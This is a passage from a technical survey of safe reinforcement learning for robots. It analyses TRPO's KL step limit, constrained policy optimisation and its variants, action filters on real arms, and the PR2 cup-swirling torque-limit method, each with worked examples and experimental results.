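TRPO also puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, so rare new actions add little to it. The mixed policy above, with α = 0.00025, has a divergence of about 0.00025 from the old policy, even if its rare actions would break the arm. The Gaussian noise prevents TRPO from learning such a policy. A Gaussian can't add a rare, violent action without moving its mean or widening its spread, and both raise the divergence. This protection comes from the engineer's choice of distribution as much as from the limit.

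### One update, step by step

Let g be the slope of the surrogate with respect to the policy's parameters, and F the Fisher matrix from Kakade's natural gradient. The approximate problem is to choose the change Δθ that maximises gᵀΔθ while keeping ½ΔθᵀFΔθ at or below δ. The best direction is the solution x of Fx = g, and the longest permitted step is

Δθ = βx, where β = √(2δ / xᵀFx)

F has one row and one column for every parameter. For the simulated walker described below, which has 8,206 parameters, F has 67 million entries, and storing and inverting it at every update would be slow. TRPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of F with a vector. Computing that product takes about as much computation as computing g. The method starts with a guess for x and improves it in rounds, each moving in a direction chosen to avoid undoing earlier progress. Schulman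 and colleagues found ten rounds sufficient, and they reduced the computation by using only a tenth of the data to calculate the products.

On the elbow, with the mean torque as the only parameter, the formula reduces to Δθ = ±σ√(2δ), which depends on the sign of g but not its size. The approximate step therefore always uses the whole limit, however weak the evidence for it, so δ is closer to the usual size of a step than to a maximum. If two torques were equally good and the recorded difference between them were pure chance, the mean would still move by 0.14σ. Under the theorem's penalty, a weak slope would produce a proportionally smaller step.

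Because both approximations can be wrong over a long step, TRPO finishes with a line search. It tries the full step, then shorter ones, until the surrogate improves and the average KL divergence in the data is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy's performance.

The line search uses only data from the old policy, so it can't detect the error in the collision example. Zhao, Li and Wen (2019), in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*, added a check that can. Their algorithm computes the ratio of the actual change in return to the change the surrogate predicted, with some allowance for sampling noise. If the ratio is too low, it rejects the new policy and reduces δ. Standard trust-region methods in numerical optimisation do the same, whereas TRPO keeps δ fixed. But measuring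 the actual return means running the new policy. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a robot the policy may cause damage before the algorithm rejects it.

### Swimming, hopping and walking

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots that move in a vertical or horizontal plane: a swimmer with two motors, a one-legged hopper with three and a two-legged walker with six. They also tested it on the pole-balancing cart. The three locomotion policies were neural networks that set joint torques and were trained from scratch. Each was updated 200 times, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01.

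Both versions of TRPO solved all the tasks. The most informative comparison is with Kakade's natural gradient, which moves in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit. With the best of the step sizes the team tried, it did well on the cart and the swimmer but never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward. Two methods that adjust the parameters by random search also did poorly on the larger problems. The results average only five runs per method, but they are good evidence that a fixed limit on the KL divergence makes learning more reliable.

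These results are much weaker evidence about whether the method protects a robot. The comparison measured total reward, and force had little effect on that reward. The swimmer's reward was its forward speed minus 0.00001 times the sum of the squared torques, so a torque of 100 units reduced the reward only as much as losing 0.1 units of speed. The hopper earned a bonus for every time step it stayed up, and its trial ended when it fell. For the walker, the researchers added a penalty for hard impacts between the feet and the ground so that it would walk smoothly instead of hopping. The penalty would have been unnecessary if small updates alone had produced gentle footsteps.

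The amount of training would also have been a problem on real hardware. The hopper and walker each used a million time steps per update. At fifty steps a second, 200 such updates would take 46 days of continuous motion, and the robot would fall repeatedly during that time.

### Tighter bounds

Later work has reduced the gap between the proved and the practical step sizes, mostly by replacing worst-case assumptions with measurements. Conservative policy iteration chooses α as if the target policy disagreed with the old one everywhere and the advantages were as spread out as they could possibly be. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) takes the actual differences into account. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) tightened the result in a longer paper, also called *Safe Policy Iteration*, where the rule is

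α = (1−γ)Ā / (γDS), up to a maximum of 1

D is the sum of the absolute differences between the target's and the old policy's action probabilities, averaged over visited states. It is 2 if the two policies disagree completely in every visited state. S is the gap between the target's average advantage in the state where it is highest and in the state where it is lowest. If the target differs from the old policy in only a tenth of visited states, D is at most 0.2, and both α and the guaranteed gain can be ten times larger than if the policies disagreed completely and Ā and S were the same.

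A second version chooses a separate α for each state. It leaves the policy unchanged in states where the target looks worse and in states the old policy never visits. That would be very useful on a robot, but it requires adjusting the policy separately in each state, and a neural network can't do this because its states share weights. The experiments used chains of states, a small prison problem and blackjack. "Safe" in the title means only that the expected return doesn't fall, and doesn't refer to physical harm.

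*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adapted the conservative approach to learned value functions. On classical control tasks, its versions of two standard deep-learning algorithms kept their lower-bound guarantee and performed at least as well as every method they were compared with.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) gives a separate guarantee for TRPO's average limit. The key step is a bound on how far the robot's state distribution can shift, measured as total variation. The shift is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation between the policies. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the average total variation between the policies can be 0.07, which makes the bound on the shift about 7. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't exclude a new policy that spends all its time in states the old one never visited. A REPS limit of 0.01 would exclude it,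 because REPS includes the states in its divergence.

Achiam also derived the most that one TRPO update can lower the expected return, assuming exact advantages:

√(2δ) γε/(1−γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With ε = 1 and the usual settings, the bound allows a loss of up to 1,400, although a policy can lose at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005. Limiting the average change gives a weaker guarantee here than limiting the change in the worst state, because it allows large changes in rare states.

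Long trials also make the guarantee pessimistic. The classical bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square of the number of steps, T. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds that grow more slowly. They studied language models, where each step is a word or part of a word, but the same mathematics applies to a robot whose trial ends in a single score between 0 and 1. One of their bounds is (4/3)T^1.5 times the worst-state KL divergence. For a trial of 1,000 steps, this bound guarantees an error below 1 if the divergence is under 0.000024, whereas the classical bound requires a divergence under 0.000001.

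That is a large improvement, but the steps it allows are still about 400 times smaller than those used in practice. In Li and colleagues' example, with 4,096 steps and a divergence of 0.0001, the bound falls from 1,677 to 4.1 at best, but the maximum score is only 1. They also prove that no limit on the average divergence, however tight, can bound the worst-state divergence.

General proofs may not be able to give a much better guarantee. Kakade and Langford state that their bound is tight, meaning that in some two-state problem the return is as low as the bound allows. A much better guarantee would therefore have to use facts about the particular robot, such as how quickly its joints can accelerate.

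With TRPO, returns mostly rose in the simulated tasks. But the theorem doesn't cover a limit of 0.01, so the reason to trust it is that it has worked in experiments.

### What a guaranteed improvement leaves out

Even if an engineer accepted the tiny steps and met all the theorem's conditions, the improvement at each step would be guaranteed "in expectation", as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. In the two-move example, raising the chance of a fast move from 1% to 6% improves the expected return but makes collisions 36 times more frequent, even though the reward includes a penalty for them. If the reward did not penalise collisions, the best policy would make every move fast and hit the table in every trial.

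Giving collisions a very large negative reward helps less than one might expect, because it also shrinks the step that the theorem allows. If each collision has a reward of −10,000, a guaranteed return does limit how often collisions can happen. But if some action reliably causes a collision, ε also rises to about 10,000, which raises C to 396 million. Even if the engineer accepts a penalty of 100, equivalent to a 1% chance of a collision, the worst-state KL divergence must stay below 0.00000025.

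Discounting also makes late accidents count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds into an elbow trial counts for 0.7% as much as an immediate one. Increasing γ to 0.999 raises this to 61%, but multiplies C by about 100.

Finally, the theorem compares policies with exploration noise, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the noise-free controller that engineers commonly run after training. That controller may well be better, but engineers would have to test it to find out.

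## Constrained policy optimisation: limiting expected harm as well as the step

TRPO's guarantee concerns expected return, so a collision matters to it only as lost reward. An alternative is to record harm separately. At every time step the robot receives a reward and also a safety cost, which might be 1 if the elbow is within a centimetre of the table and 0 otherwise. The engineer sets a budget, d, for the expected total cost. The problem is then to

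maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, with J_C = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where π is the policy and c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive time steps. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) It can have several costs, each with its own budget.

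The rescue rover's 20% ceiling on unsafe trials was a budget of this kind, for a controller with six adjustable numbers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks with thousands of parameters. Its method, CPO, aims to keep every policy within the budget throughout training, which matters a great deal if the training takes place on a robot.

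### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

CPO estimates the new policy's expected harm much as TRPO estimates its return. It takes the old policy's measured harm and adds the extra harm expected from the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited. Like TRPO's surrogate, the estimate therefore ignores that the new policy may visit different states, so a harmful policy can appear to be within the limit.

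In the two-move task from the previous section, two fast moves in a row slam the arm into the table. Suppose each collision counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit on expected harm is 0.005 per trial, which allows a collision rate of 0.5%. The old policy moves fast 1% of the time. If an update raises this to 21%, the predicted collision rate is 0.41%, which is within the limit. The actual rate is 4.41%, nearly nine times the limit.

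With a KL limit of 0.01, the update can raise the chance of a fast move only to about 3.1%. The predicted collision rate is then 0.05% and the actual rate is 0.10%. The prediction is still half the true figure, but the error is now small compared with the budget. The step limit therefore helps safety by keeping the estimate of harm roughly right, which is a more specific role than the general argument for small steps gives it.

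Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update, which adds a margin to the predicted cost to cover this error. This update would keep every policy within the budget if the starting policy was, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice. CPO leaves out the margin and instead uses a fixed limit on the average KL divergence.

### One update

Let g be the slope of the predicted return with respect to the policy's parameters, b the slope of the predicted cost, F the Fisher matrix from TRPO, and c the amount by which the old policy exceeds its budget (negative if it is under). CPO uses TRPO's approximations, with a straight line for the cost as well, and looks for the change Δθ that maximises gᵀΔθ subject to

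- c + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0
- ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

Solving this directly for thousands of parameters would be slow. As in REPS, the trick is to give each condition a price, λ for the step limit and ν for the budget, and solve for the prices instead. With one budget there are only two unknowns, and a formula gives them exactly. The update is

Δθ = F⁻¹(g − νb)/λ

If the TRPO step would keep the predicted cost within the budget, ν is zero and the algorithm takes that step. Otherwise it subtracts enough of the cost slope to stay within the budget. It then runs TRPO's line search, with an added check on the predicted cost.

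Sometimes no policy within the step limit would meet the budget. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest permitted step that reduces the cost:

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀF⁻¹b) F⁻¹b

This recovery step changes the policy between trials, whereas a recovery policy, covered in a later section, is a separate controller that takes over during a trial.

Suppose the arm also has a motor at the wrist, and both motors have exploration noise with a σ of 1 newton-metre. An extra newton-metre at the elbow adds 4 to the predicted return and 1 to the predicted cost. An extra newton-metre at the wrist adds 3 to the return and nothing to the cost. The table shows the update CPO would choose with δ = 0.01.

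| Cost before the update | Change at elbow (N·m) | Change at wrist (N·m) | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 under budget | +0.113 | +0.085 | +0.113 | +0.71 |
| 0.05 under budget | +0.050 | +0.132 | +0.050 | +0.60 |
| exactly on budget | 0 | +0.141 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 0.10 over budget | −0.100 | +0.100 | −0.100 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 over budget | −0.141 | 0 | −0.141 | −0.57 |

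All five steps have a KL divergence of 0.01, but one raises the expected harm by 0.113 and another lowers it by 0.141. A step limit alone would allow both or neither. The budget changes the direction of the step, whose length the step limit sets.

### How far the cost can overrun

Because CPO leaves out the margin, a new policy can exceed its budget. The worst-case loss of return is the same as for one TRPO update, and Achiam and colleagues prove a matching bound on the cost:

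J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the average change in expected future cost caused by the new policy's choice of action, measured in the state where that change is largest. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows an overrun of about 1,400 ε_C. With ε_C = 1, this is as loose as the bound on lost return, since a cost of 1 at every time step has a discounted total of only 100. The bound guarantees an overrun below 1 only if ε_C is below about 0.0007, which means that the new policy's choice of action hardly changes expected future cost in any state. The bound also assumes exact advantages and an update that meets the predicted budget, so it doesn't cover recovery steps.

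To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. In most of their experiments, the cost included a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few time steps, usually 20. The cost therefore rose when the robot approached danger, as well as when it reached it.

### Circles, apples and bombs

The team tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the reward was highest for running fast around a wide circle, but each time step outside a narrow strip across the middle incurred a cost of 1. For the ant and the humanoid, the circle's radius was 10 units and the strip extended about 3 units either side of the centre. The budget was 5 for the point mass and 10 for the other two. In the Gather task, which the team ran only with the point mass and the ant, an apple earned a reward of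 10 and a bomb incurred a cost of 1. The budget was 0.1 bombs for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. All the methods compared used γ = 0.995 and a step limit of 0.01.

Policies trained with TRPO, which had no cost budget, learned to violate the constraint. CPO brought the cost close to the budget in every task and kept it there, matching the budget almost exactly in the point-mass tasks. Both methods had the same step limit, so the budget must explain the difference.

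A third method, run on the ant, also had a budget and the same step limit, but it adjusted the penalty for harm gradually, raising it a little after each update that went over budget. The ant stayed roughly within its budget for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and harm rose sharply before the penalty had increased enough to limit it. Learning a new skill made the robot much more dangerous, although every update was small. CPO avoids this delay by recalculating the penalty from scratch at each update.

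A fixed penalty for harm did badly too. The ant collected plenty of reward but incurred massive costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and when the penalty was raised to 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to collect any reward.

These results show that a budget can control average harm in simulation. They provide little evidence about how small each policy update needs to be, because no experiment varied the step limit. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps of data, which at fifty steps a second is about 17 or 33 minutes of continuous motion.

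### What an average budget permits

A budget of 0.1 bombs lets the robot hit a bomb in one trial out of ten. A budget of 10 unsafe time steps lets the humanoid leave its strip in every trial. The budget also covers only harms defined as costs, so in the Circle task the humanoid could fall over without any safety cost.

One remedy is to set a smaller budget. If each unsafe time step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of any violation in a trial can't exceed the expected cost, so a budget of 0.001 limits that probability to one in a thousand. Discounting weakens this limit considerably, because later violations add less to the expected cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the weakened limit in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a humanoid with a target of at most 10% unsafe trials, using trials of 500 time steps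 and γ = 0.99. With those values, the formula gives an upper limit of about 300% on the probability of a violation, which rules nothing out. Their policies did far better than this in practice, but the budget doesn't prove that they would.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the only sensible budget is zero when a violation would be catastrophic, and show that CPO can stall under such a budget. In their counterexample, a robot in the first state can choose action a, which leads to a second state, or an alternative that earns no reward and does no harm. In the second state, action b earns a reward and action a can cause harm. The best policy, a and then b, is perfectly safe.

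Suppose the starting policy chooses a in the first state 10% of the time and sometimes picks each action in the second state, so its expected cost is above zero. No update can reduce the probability of a harmful action to zero under the KL limit, because the divergence would be infinite. CPO therefore never meets the budget and takes recovery steps forever. These steps never make the robot more likely to enter the second state, since that would increase the expected harm. The robot therefore learns to avoid the second state, where the reward is, before it has learned to behave safely there, and its return never exceeds a tenth of the best possible.

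CPO stalls in this example only because the budget is zero. With any positive budget, repeated recovery steps would eventually bring the cost below it, and CPO could then start increasing the reward. But when Wagner and colleagues gave CPO and several similar methods a budget of 15, the robots became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward.

Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest cost reduction that the step limit allows, 75% in the main experiments. It can use the rest of the step to increase the reward. In the last row of the table above, this would reduce the cost by 0.106 instead of 0.141, and the predicted return would fall by as little as 0.14 instead of 0.57. The practical algorithm mixes the best step for reward with the best step for cost, and its predicted return would fall by 0.39. Wagner and colleagues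 prove that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the exact version's cost converges to the lowest possible value and its return to the highest available at that cost.

They compared it with ten existing methods on simulated robots, training each for 20 million time steps with a budget of zero. In the table, "safe reward" is the average return, counting any trial with a violation as zero.

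| Task | CPO: trials without a violation | CPO: safe reward | SB-TRPO: trials without a violation | SB-TRPO: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 7.5 |
| Point, push | 77% | −1.2 | 79% | 0.33 |
| Car, push | 93% | −1.3 | 71% | 0.38 |
| Point, goal | 86% | −1.3 | 68% | 1.6 |
| Car, goal | 82% | −0.73 | 66% | 1.4 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 880 | 100% | 860 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 99% | −3.8 | 98% | 48 |

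CPO seemed to stall on most of the tasks. On the car's circle task, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, which Wagner and colleagues take as a sign that it spent much of its time in recovery. But on the hopper, it did slightly better than SB-TRPO.

SB-TRPO's extra reward often came with reduced safety. On both goal tasks, about a third of its trials included a violation, roughly twice CPO's rate. Neither method comes near zero harm on the hard tasks, even with a zero budget and small steps. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of this gap to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and they recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use. They don't address safety during training.

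### From simulation to a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues applied a constrained method to two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their algorithm first computes an ordinary update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which a later section covers. It keeps this update if the predicted cost is acceptable. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest change to the weights that meets a condition on the cost. If the average KL divergence of the substitute exceeds 0.08, the algorithm halves the step up to four times.

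The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture. While squatting, for instance, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. In simulation, the squatting policy was safer and better at the task than one trained with CPO. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty value, which varied greatly from task to task.

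On the hardware, the humanoid performed the learned motions, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues describe these results in words and pictures but don't count violations. More importantly, all the updates happened in simulation. Training the squat took about 590 million time steps, and the robot then ran the finished policy. The experiment is evidence that a policy trained under a budget can work on a real humanoid, but can't show whether limiting updates protects a robot while it learns.

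There is also a large gap between the method's theory and the experiments. If the starting policy is unsafe, the theory guarantees that the violation shrinks at a certain rate, down to a level set by estimation error. With the settings used for squatting, that rate would remove only about 6% of the initial violation over all of training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions and that its guarantees are loose.

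*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee. The method starts with a simple controller that provably keeps the machine stable, and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. Before each update, the algorithm tries several small changes to the network's weights and records how each affects a set of safety measurements. If the measurements vary smoothly enough with the weights, the algorithm can use these trials to find a safe region of weights. It then moves the proposed update to the nearest point in that region. It tests the result and tightens the region if the test fails, so every policy it accepts has passed all the safety tests.

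The protection comes from the safe starting controller and the tests. Those tests cover a finite set of situations, and the algorithm estimates the required smoothness from samples. Cao and colleagues tried the method only on a curve-fitting problem and a simulated mass moving along a line. In the simulation, the policy learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert and moved towards the expert's behaviour, but it kept the stability of the original controller. Running the algorithm's tests on a real robot would carry the same risk as Zhao and colleagues' check on TRPO's updates.

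### A danger that no update caused

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available reaching policy on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. The policy had worked normally from its usual starting pose. When they started the arm from the manufacturer's default pose instead, a joint went past its limit and the arm's safety system shut it down. The policy was the same in both cases, so the KL divergence was zero and no limit on updates could have prevented the failure.

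An action filter did prevent it. A thousand times a second, the filter takes the torques that the policy requests and finds the closest motion that respects limits on joint position, speed, torque and distance between the arm's parts. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊, the permitted acceleration is at most

−λ × speed + (λ²/4ζ²) × (q₊ − q)

where λ and ζ are constants that the engineer chooses (this λ has nothing to do with CPO's price). Take λ = 10 per second and ζ = 1. A joint 0.1 radians from its limit and approaching it at 0.2 radians per second may still accelerate by 0.5 radians per second squared. If it approaches at 0.5 radians per second, it must brake by at least 2.5. The filter starts braking before the joint reaches its limit, and it does so whatever the policy requests. In normal use, its effect on the arm's path was statistically within half a millimetre.

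The filter acts on each command as the robot moves, whereas CPO limits the average cost over many trials. Muraccioli and colleagues didn't compare their filter with CPO, but they ran it on a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy had learned under safety constraints. Without the filter, the policy broke the robot's limits about ten times a second, and nearly nine of those violations were of torque limits that had been included in its training. The better of two versions of the filter eliminated the torque violations and left 0.8 violations a second, all for excessive joint speed.

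The filter needs an accurate model of the robot, and the H1's official model was wrong about its mass by more than 8 kilograms. On uneven ground in simulation, the limits sometimes conflicted, so no motion satisfied them all and the filter had to use a cruder rule. The filter is also meant only to enforce limits, which does not prevent falls. In simulated trials with fast walking commands, the unfiltered policy usually ended by exceeding a joint limit, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the better version of the filter, it exceeded none and lasted 3.1 seconds, but every trial ended in a fall.

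## A robot arm carrying a full cup: turning a step limit into a torque limit

The filter on the Kinova arm enforced the same limits regardless of how well the policy was doing. Another option is to start a robot with weak motors and allow it more force as it proves safe. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to the PR2, a two-armed research robot, and tests it on swirling a full cup without spilling. The method uses TRPO's step limit to predict how much more dangerous the next policy could be, then sets the motors' torque limit based on that prediction.

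Held and colleagues worry that a robot that learns while it works might suddenly change its parameters and crash. They give a self-driving car and a quadrotor as possible examples but don't cite a case where this happened. TRPO already rules out very large updates, so they need to know how much harm a permitted update could do.

### A budget for damage

The engineer first defines what counts as unsafe. For the cup, a time step is unsafe if the hand tilts further than the angle at which the contents might spill. Let p be the fraction of time steps that are unsafe, and T the largest torque that any joint may apply. Held and colleagues assume that damage happens only in unsafe time steps, and that the most damage one such step can do is proportional to T. If damage is measured in units of torque, this gives

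expected damage per time step ≤ p × T

The engineer then sets a budget D and requires p × T ≤ D. With D = 0.5, the value used in most of the simulated tests, this allows the robot to be unsafe all the time at 0.5 newton-metres, but at most a sixth of the time at 3 newton-metres.

They didn't measure how damage depends on torque, though they note that another formula could replace the proportional one. The assumption that less force means less harm suits a cup better than many other tasks. A walking robot that has started to fall needs torque to catch itself, and an arm with very weak motors may not be able to hold itself up. The PR2's arms are a favourable case because springs counterbalance them, as the training slides in Willow Garage's *pr2 maintenance* show.

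### How many actions one update can change

A batch of trials shows how often the old policy was unsafe under the old torque limit. The next batch will use a new policy and a new limit, so the method adds a margin for each.

The first margin covers the torque limit. The robot reduces any requested torque above the limit to the limit itself, so raising the limit affects only requests at or above the old limit. Suppose the elbow's mean torque is 1 newton-metre, its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 2. About 16% of requests will reach the limit. The method assumes all of these will become unsafe, however little the limit rises.

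The second margin covers the policy update. If σ stays the same, the step limit δ lets the mean torque move by σ√(2δ). The bell curves of the old and new policies then cross halfway between their means, and the area under both curves is

overlap = 2Φ(−√(δ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This overlap is the share of actions that the update leaves alone. At δ = 0.05, √(δ/2) is 0.158 and Φ(−0.158) is 0.437, so the overlap is about 0.87. The update can change 13% of actions, and the method again assumes that every changed action is unsafe. At δ = 0.01 the overlap is 0.94, and the margin falls to about 6%.

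The changed share is the total variation between the two policies. It is the same for one joint as for all seven together, because a single KL limit covers them all.

The next torque limit is the budget divided by the worst-case unsafe rate:

T = D / (p + torque margin + policy margin)

The table shows the result for a budget of 0.5 and a maximum of 3 newton-metres, assuming 5% of requested torques reach the old limit.

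| Unsafe time steps in the last batch | Next torque limit at δ = 0.05 | Next torque limit at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64 N·m | 0.71 N·m |
| 20% | 1.33 N·m | 1.63 N·m |
| 5% | 2.22 N·m | 3.00 N·m |
| 0% | 2.85 N·m | 3.00 N·m |

A tighter step limit therefore lets the robot use more torque. At δ = 0.05, even a robot with a perfect record can't use the full 3 newton-metres.

The rule is very conservative. When the torque limit is very low, most requests exceed it, and the predicted unsafe rate can be above 100%. The algorithm then picks a lower torque than it would for a robot that was unsafe all the time.

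Held and colleagues also let the torque limit rise by at most 5% per update, so that the robot keeps visiting roughly the same states. At that rate, going from 0.1 to 3 newton-metres takes at least 70 updates. Each update used five trials of 200 time steps, or 50 seconds of motion in total, so the robot needs almost an hour of motion to reach the full torque limit.

### Swirling the cup

The team first trained the policy in simulation, with δ = 0.01 and 50 trials per update. To help it adapt quickly to the new environment, they fine-tuned it there with δ = 0.05 and five trials per update. Each update could therefore move the mean torque more than twice as far, using a tenth of the data, in the phase where safety mattered most. They relied on the torque limit for protection.

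The network also received the current torque limit as an input, which helped it adapt faster. But this means raising the limit can change the torques the policy chooses even when they are well below the limit, and the first margin doesn't include those changes.

In the simulated tests, the policy controlled a PR2 whose masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than in training and whose moments of inertia were 10 times smaller. A given torque therefore accelerated the arm much faster than it had in training. One robot had an adaptive torque limit that started at 0.1 newton-metres, and the other had a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres. Both robots were often unsafe at first. Over five runs each, the adaptive limit kept expected damage within the budget, while the fixed limit led to much more damage, especially early on.

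"Expected damage" here is calculated as p × T, so part of this result is arithmetic. A fixed limit of 0.5 newton-metres would also have met the budget in every run, because p can't exceed 1. The adaptive limit's advantage is that it lets the robot use more torque later.

The team then removed the margins, first one at a time and then both together. Each of these versions exceeded the damage budget, and only the full method stayed within it. This is good evidence that the measured unsafe rate needs an added margin, but weaker evidence that the KL divergence predicts danger. With δ fixed, the formula for the policy margin gives 13 percentage points at every update, whatever the update did, so adding 13 points for any other reason would have produced the same torques. The fine-tuning experiments didn't compare different step limits either.

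When Held and colleagues varied the damage budget, some runs exceeded it. They attribute this to chance variation in small batches, and with larger batches every run stayed within the budget.

The real PR2's joints had far more friction than expected, a mismatch in the opposite direction from the one in the simulated test. To get the arm moving, the team scaled up the policy's torques by 30% and started the limit at 1.8 newton-metres, with a budget of 1.3. The method requires the first limit to be below the budget, so that even a robot that is always unsafe stays within it. Starting at 1.8 newton-metres broke this condition, and the robot would have exceeded the budget if it had been unsafe more than 72% of the time at that limit, but it stayed within the budget in all three runs. The team had also halved the variance of the exploration noise to avoid unsafe random actions.

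Only the final test measured actual damage, by counting how many almonds fell out of a full cup in 10,000 time steps, or 8.3 minutes. Over five repeats, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the adaptive torque limit and 18.2 without a torque limit, a statistically significant difference.

The comparison provides almost no evidence about small policy steps, though, because Held and colleagues describe the comparison robot only as having no torque limits, so it presumably learned with the same step limit. A cautious fixed torque limit might have worked as well. If the almond runs used the same settings as the other real-robot runs, they covered only ten batches of trials, and the 5% rule would have kept the limit below 3 newton-metres throughout.

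### A small change in each time step, a large one in each trial

The 13% margin applies to a single time step, but a trial has 200 of them. Suppose the old and new policies run side by side with shared random numbers, as in Schulman and colleagues' proof, and choose the same action 87% of the time. After five or six steps, about a quarter of a second, they are more likely than not to have chosen different actions at least once. The chance that they choose the same action at all 200 steps is about two in a trillion.

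That overstates the difference, because many of the changed torques could easily have come from either policy. It is fairer to apply the overlap formula to whole trials. The KL divergences of the separate steps add up, so 200 steps with a divergence of 0.05 each give a total of 10 for the trial. The overlap is then 2Φ(−√5), or 2.5%. At δ = 0.01, the overlap is 32%. If every changed trial were unsafe, as the method assumes for actions, one update could raise the share of unsafe trials by 97 percentage points at δ = 0.05 and by 68 at δ = 0.01.

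The fraction of time the cup spends tilted is a sensible measure of spilling, because almonds fall out a few at a time. A single bad time step can cause a collision, so this kind of measure is less suitable there. An unsafe rate of 0.5% could mean one such step in every trial.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the traditional way to limit risk over a whole path. It relies on Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep unsafe trials below one in ten with this method, a robot with 200-step trials would have to keep the risk in each step below 0.05%, while the margin for a single update at δ = 0.05 is 250 times that.

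An engineer could instead limit the probability of an unsafe trial directly. Mestres and colleagues tried this on their humanoid and drone tasks, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the algorithm had little to learn from when it received only one safe-or-unsafe signal per trial. They went back to using a cost at each time step.

### When the update leads to new states

The overlap calculation also treats the average KL limit as if it held in each state. This is mostly harmless as long as the robot keeps visiting the same states. Suppose an update puts all its change into 1% of visited states. The divergence there can reach 5, which is enough to change 89% of the actions in those states but only 0.9% of actions overall. The 13% figure assumes the change is spread evenly, which alters the most actions. If the update also changes σ, the margin should be slightly larger. An inequality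 that Achiam and colleagues use for CPO caps the average change at √(δ/2), or 16%, whatever the shape of the distributions.

The calculation fails if the new policy takes the robot into the heavily changed states more often. Held and colleagues estimate both margins from the states that the old policy visited under the old torque limit, an approximation they note is often made in policy gradient methods. In those methods, an error in the approximation mainly slows learning or spoils an update, but here it can let the torque limit rise too far.

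A small step limit alone doesn't justify the approximation. With the γ of 0.95 that Held and colleagues used, Achiam's bound on the shift in states is 19 times the average change in actions. The bound is about 240% at δ = 0.05 and 107% at δ = 0.01, and since the shift can't exceed 100% anyway, it doesn't rule anything out. David Held also co-wrote the CPO paper, which appeared in the same month and says the cup method's assumptions "restrict the applicability" of the approach.

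The arm's natural damping makes small disturbances die out, but it doesn't always stop a learned policy's small errors from growing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied robots that learn by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. They show that in some systems, a copy that is very accurate in the states the expert visits still drifts away from the expert by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the trial. This can happen even if disturbances die out both when the system runs on its own and when the expert controls it, because the copy's small errors can form a new, unstable feedback loop.

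Their examples are worst cases, and their learner collects no new data while learning, whereas the PR2 collected new data every 50 seconds. They also prove that errors grow much less if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, and exploration noise should provide some of that variety. Still, their result means we can't defend the method by arguing that a stable arm must behave much the same after a small change in its policy.

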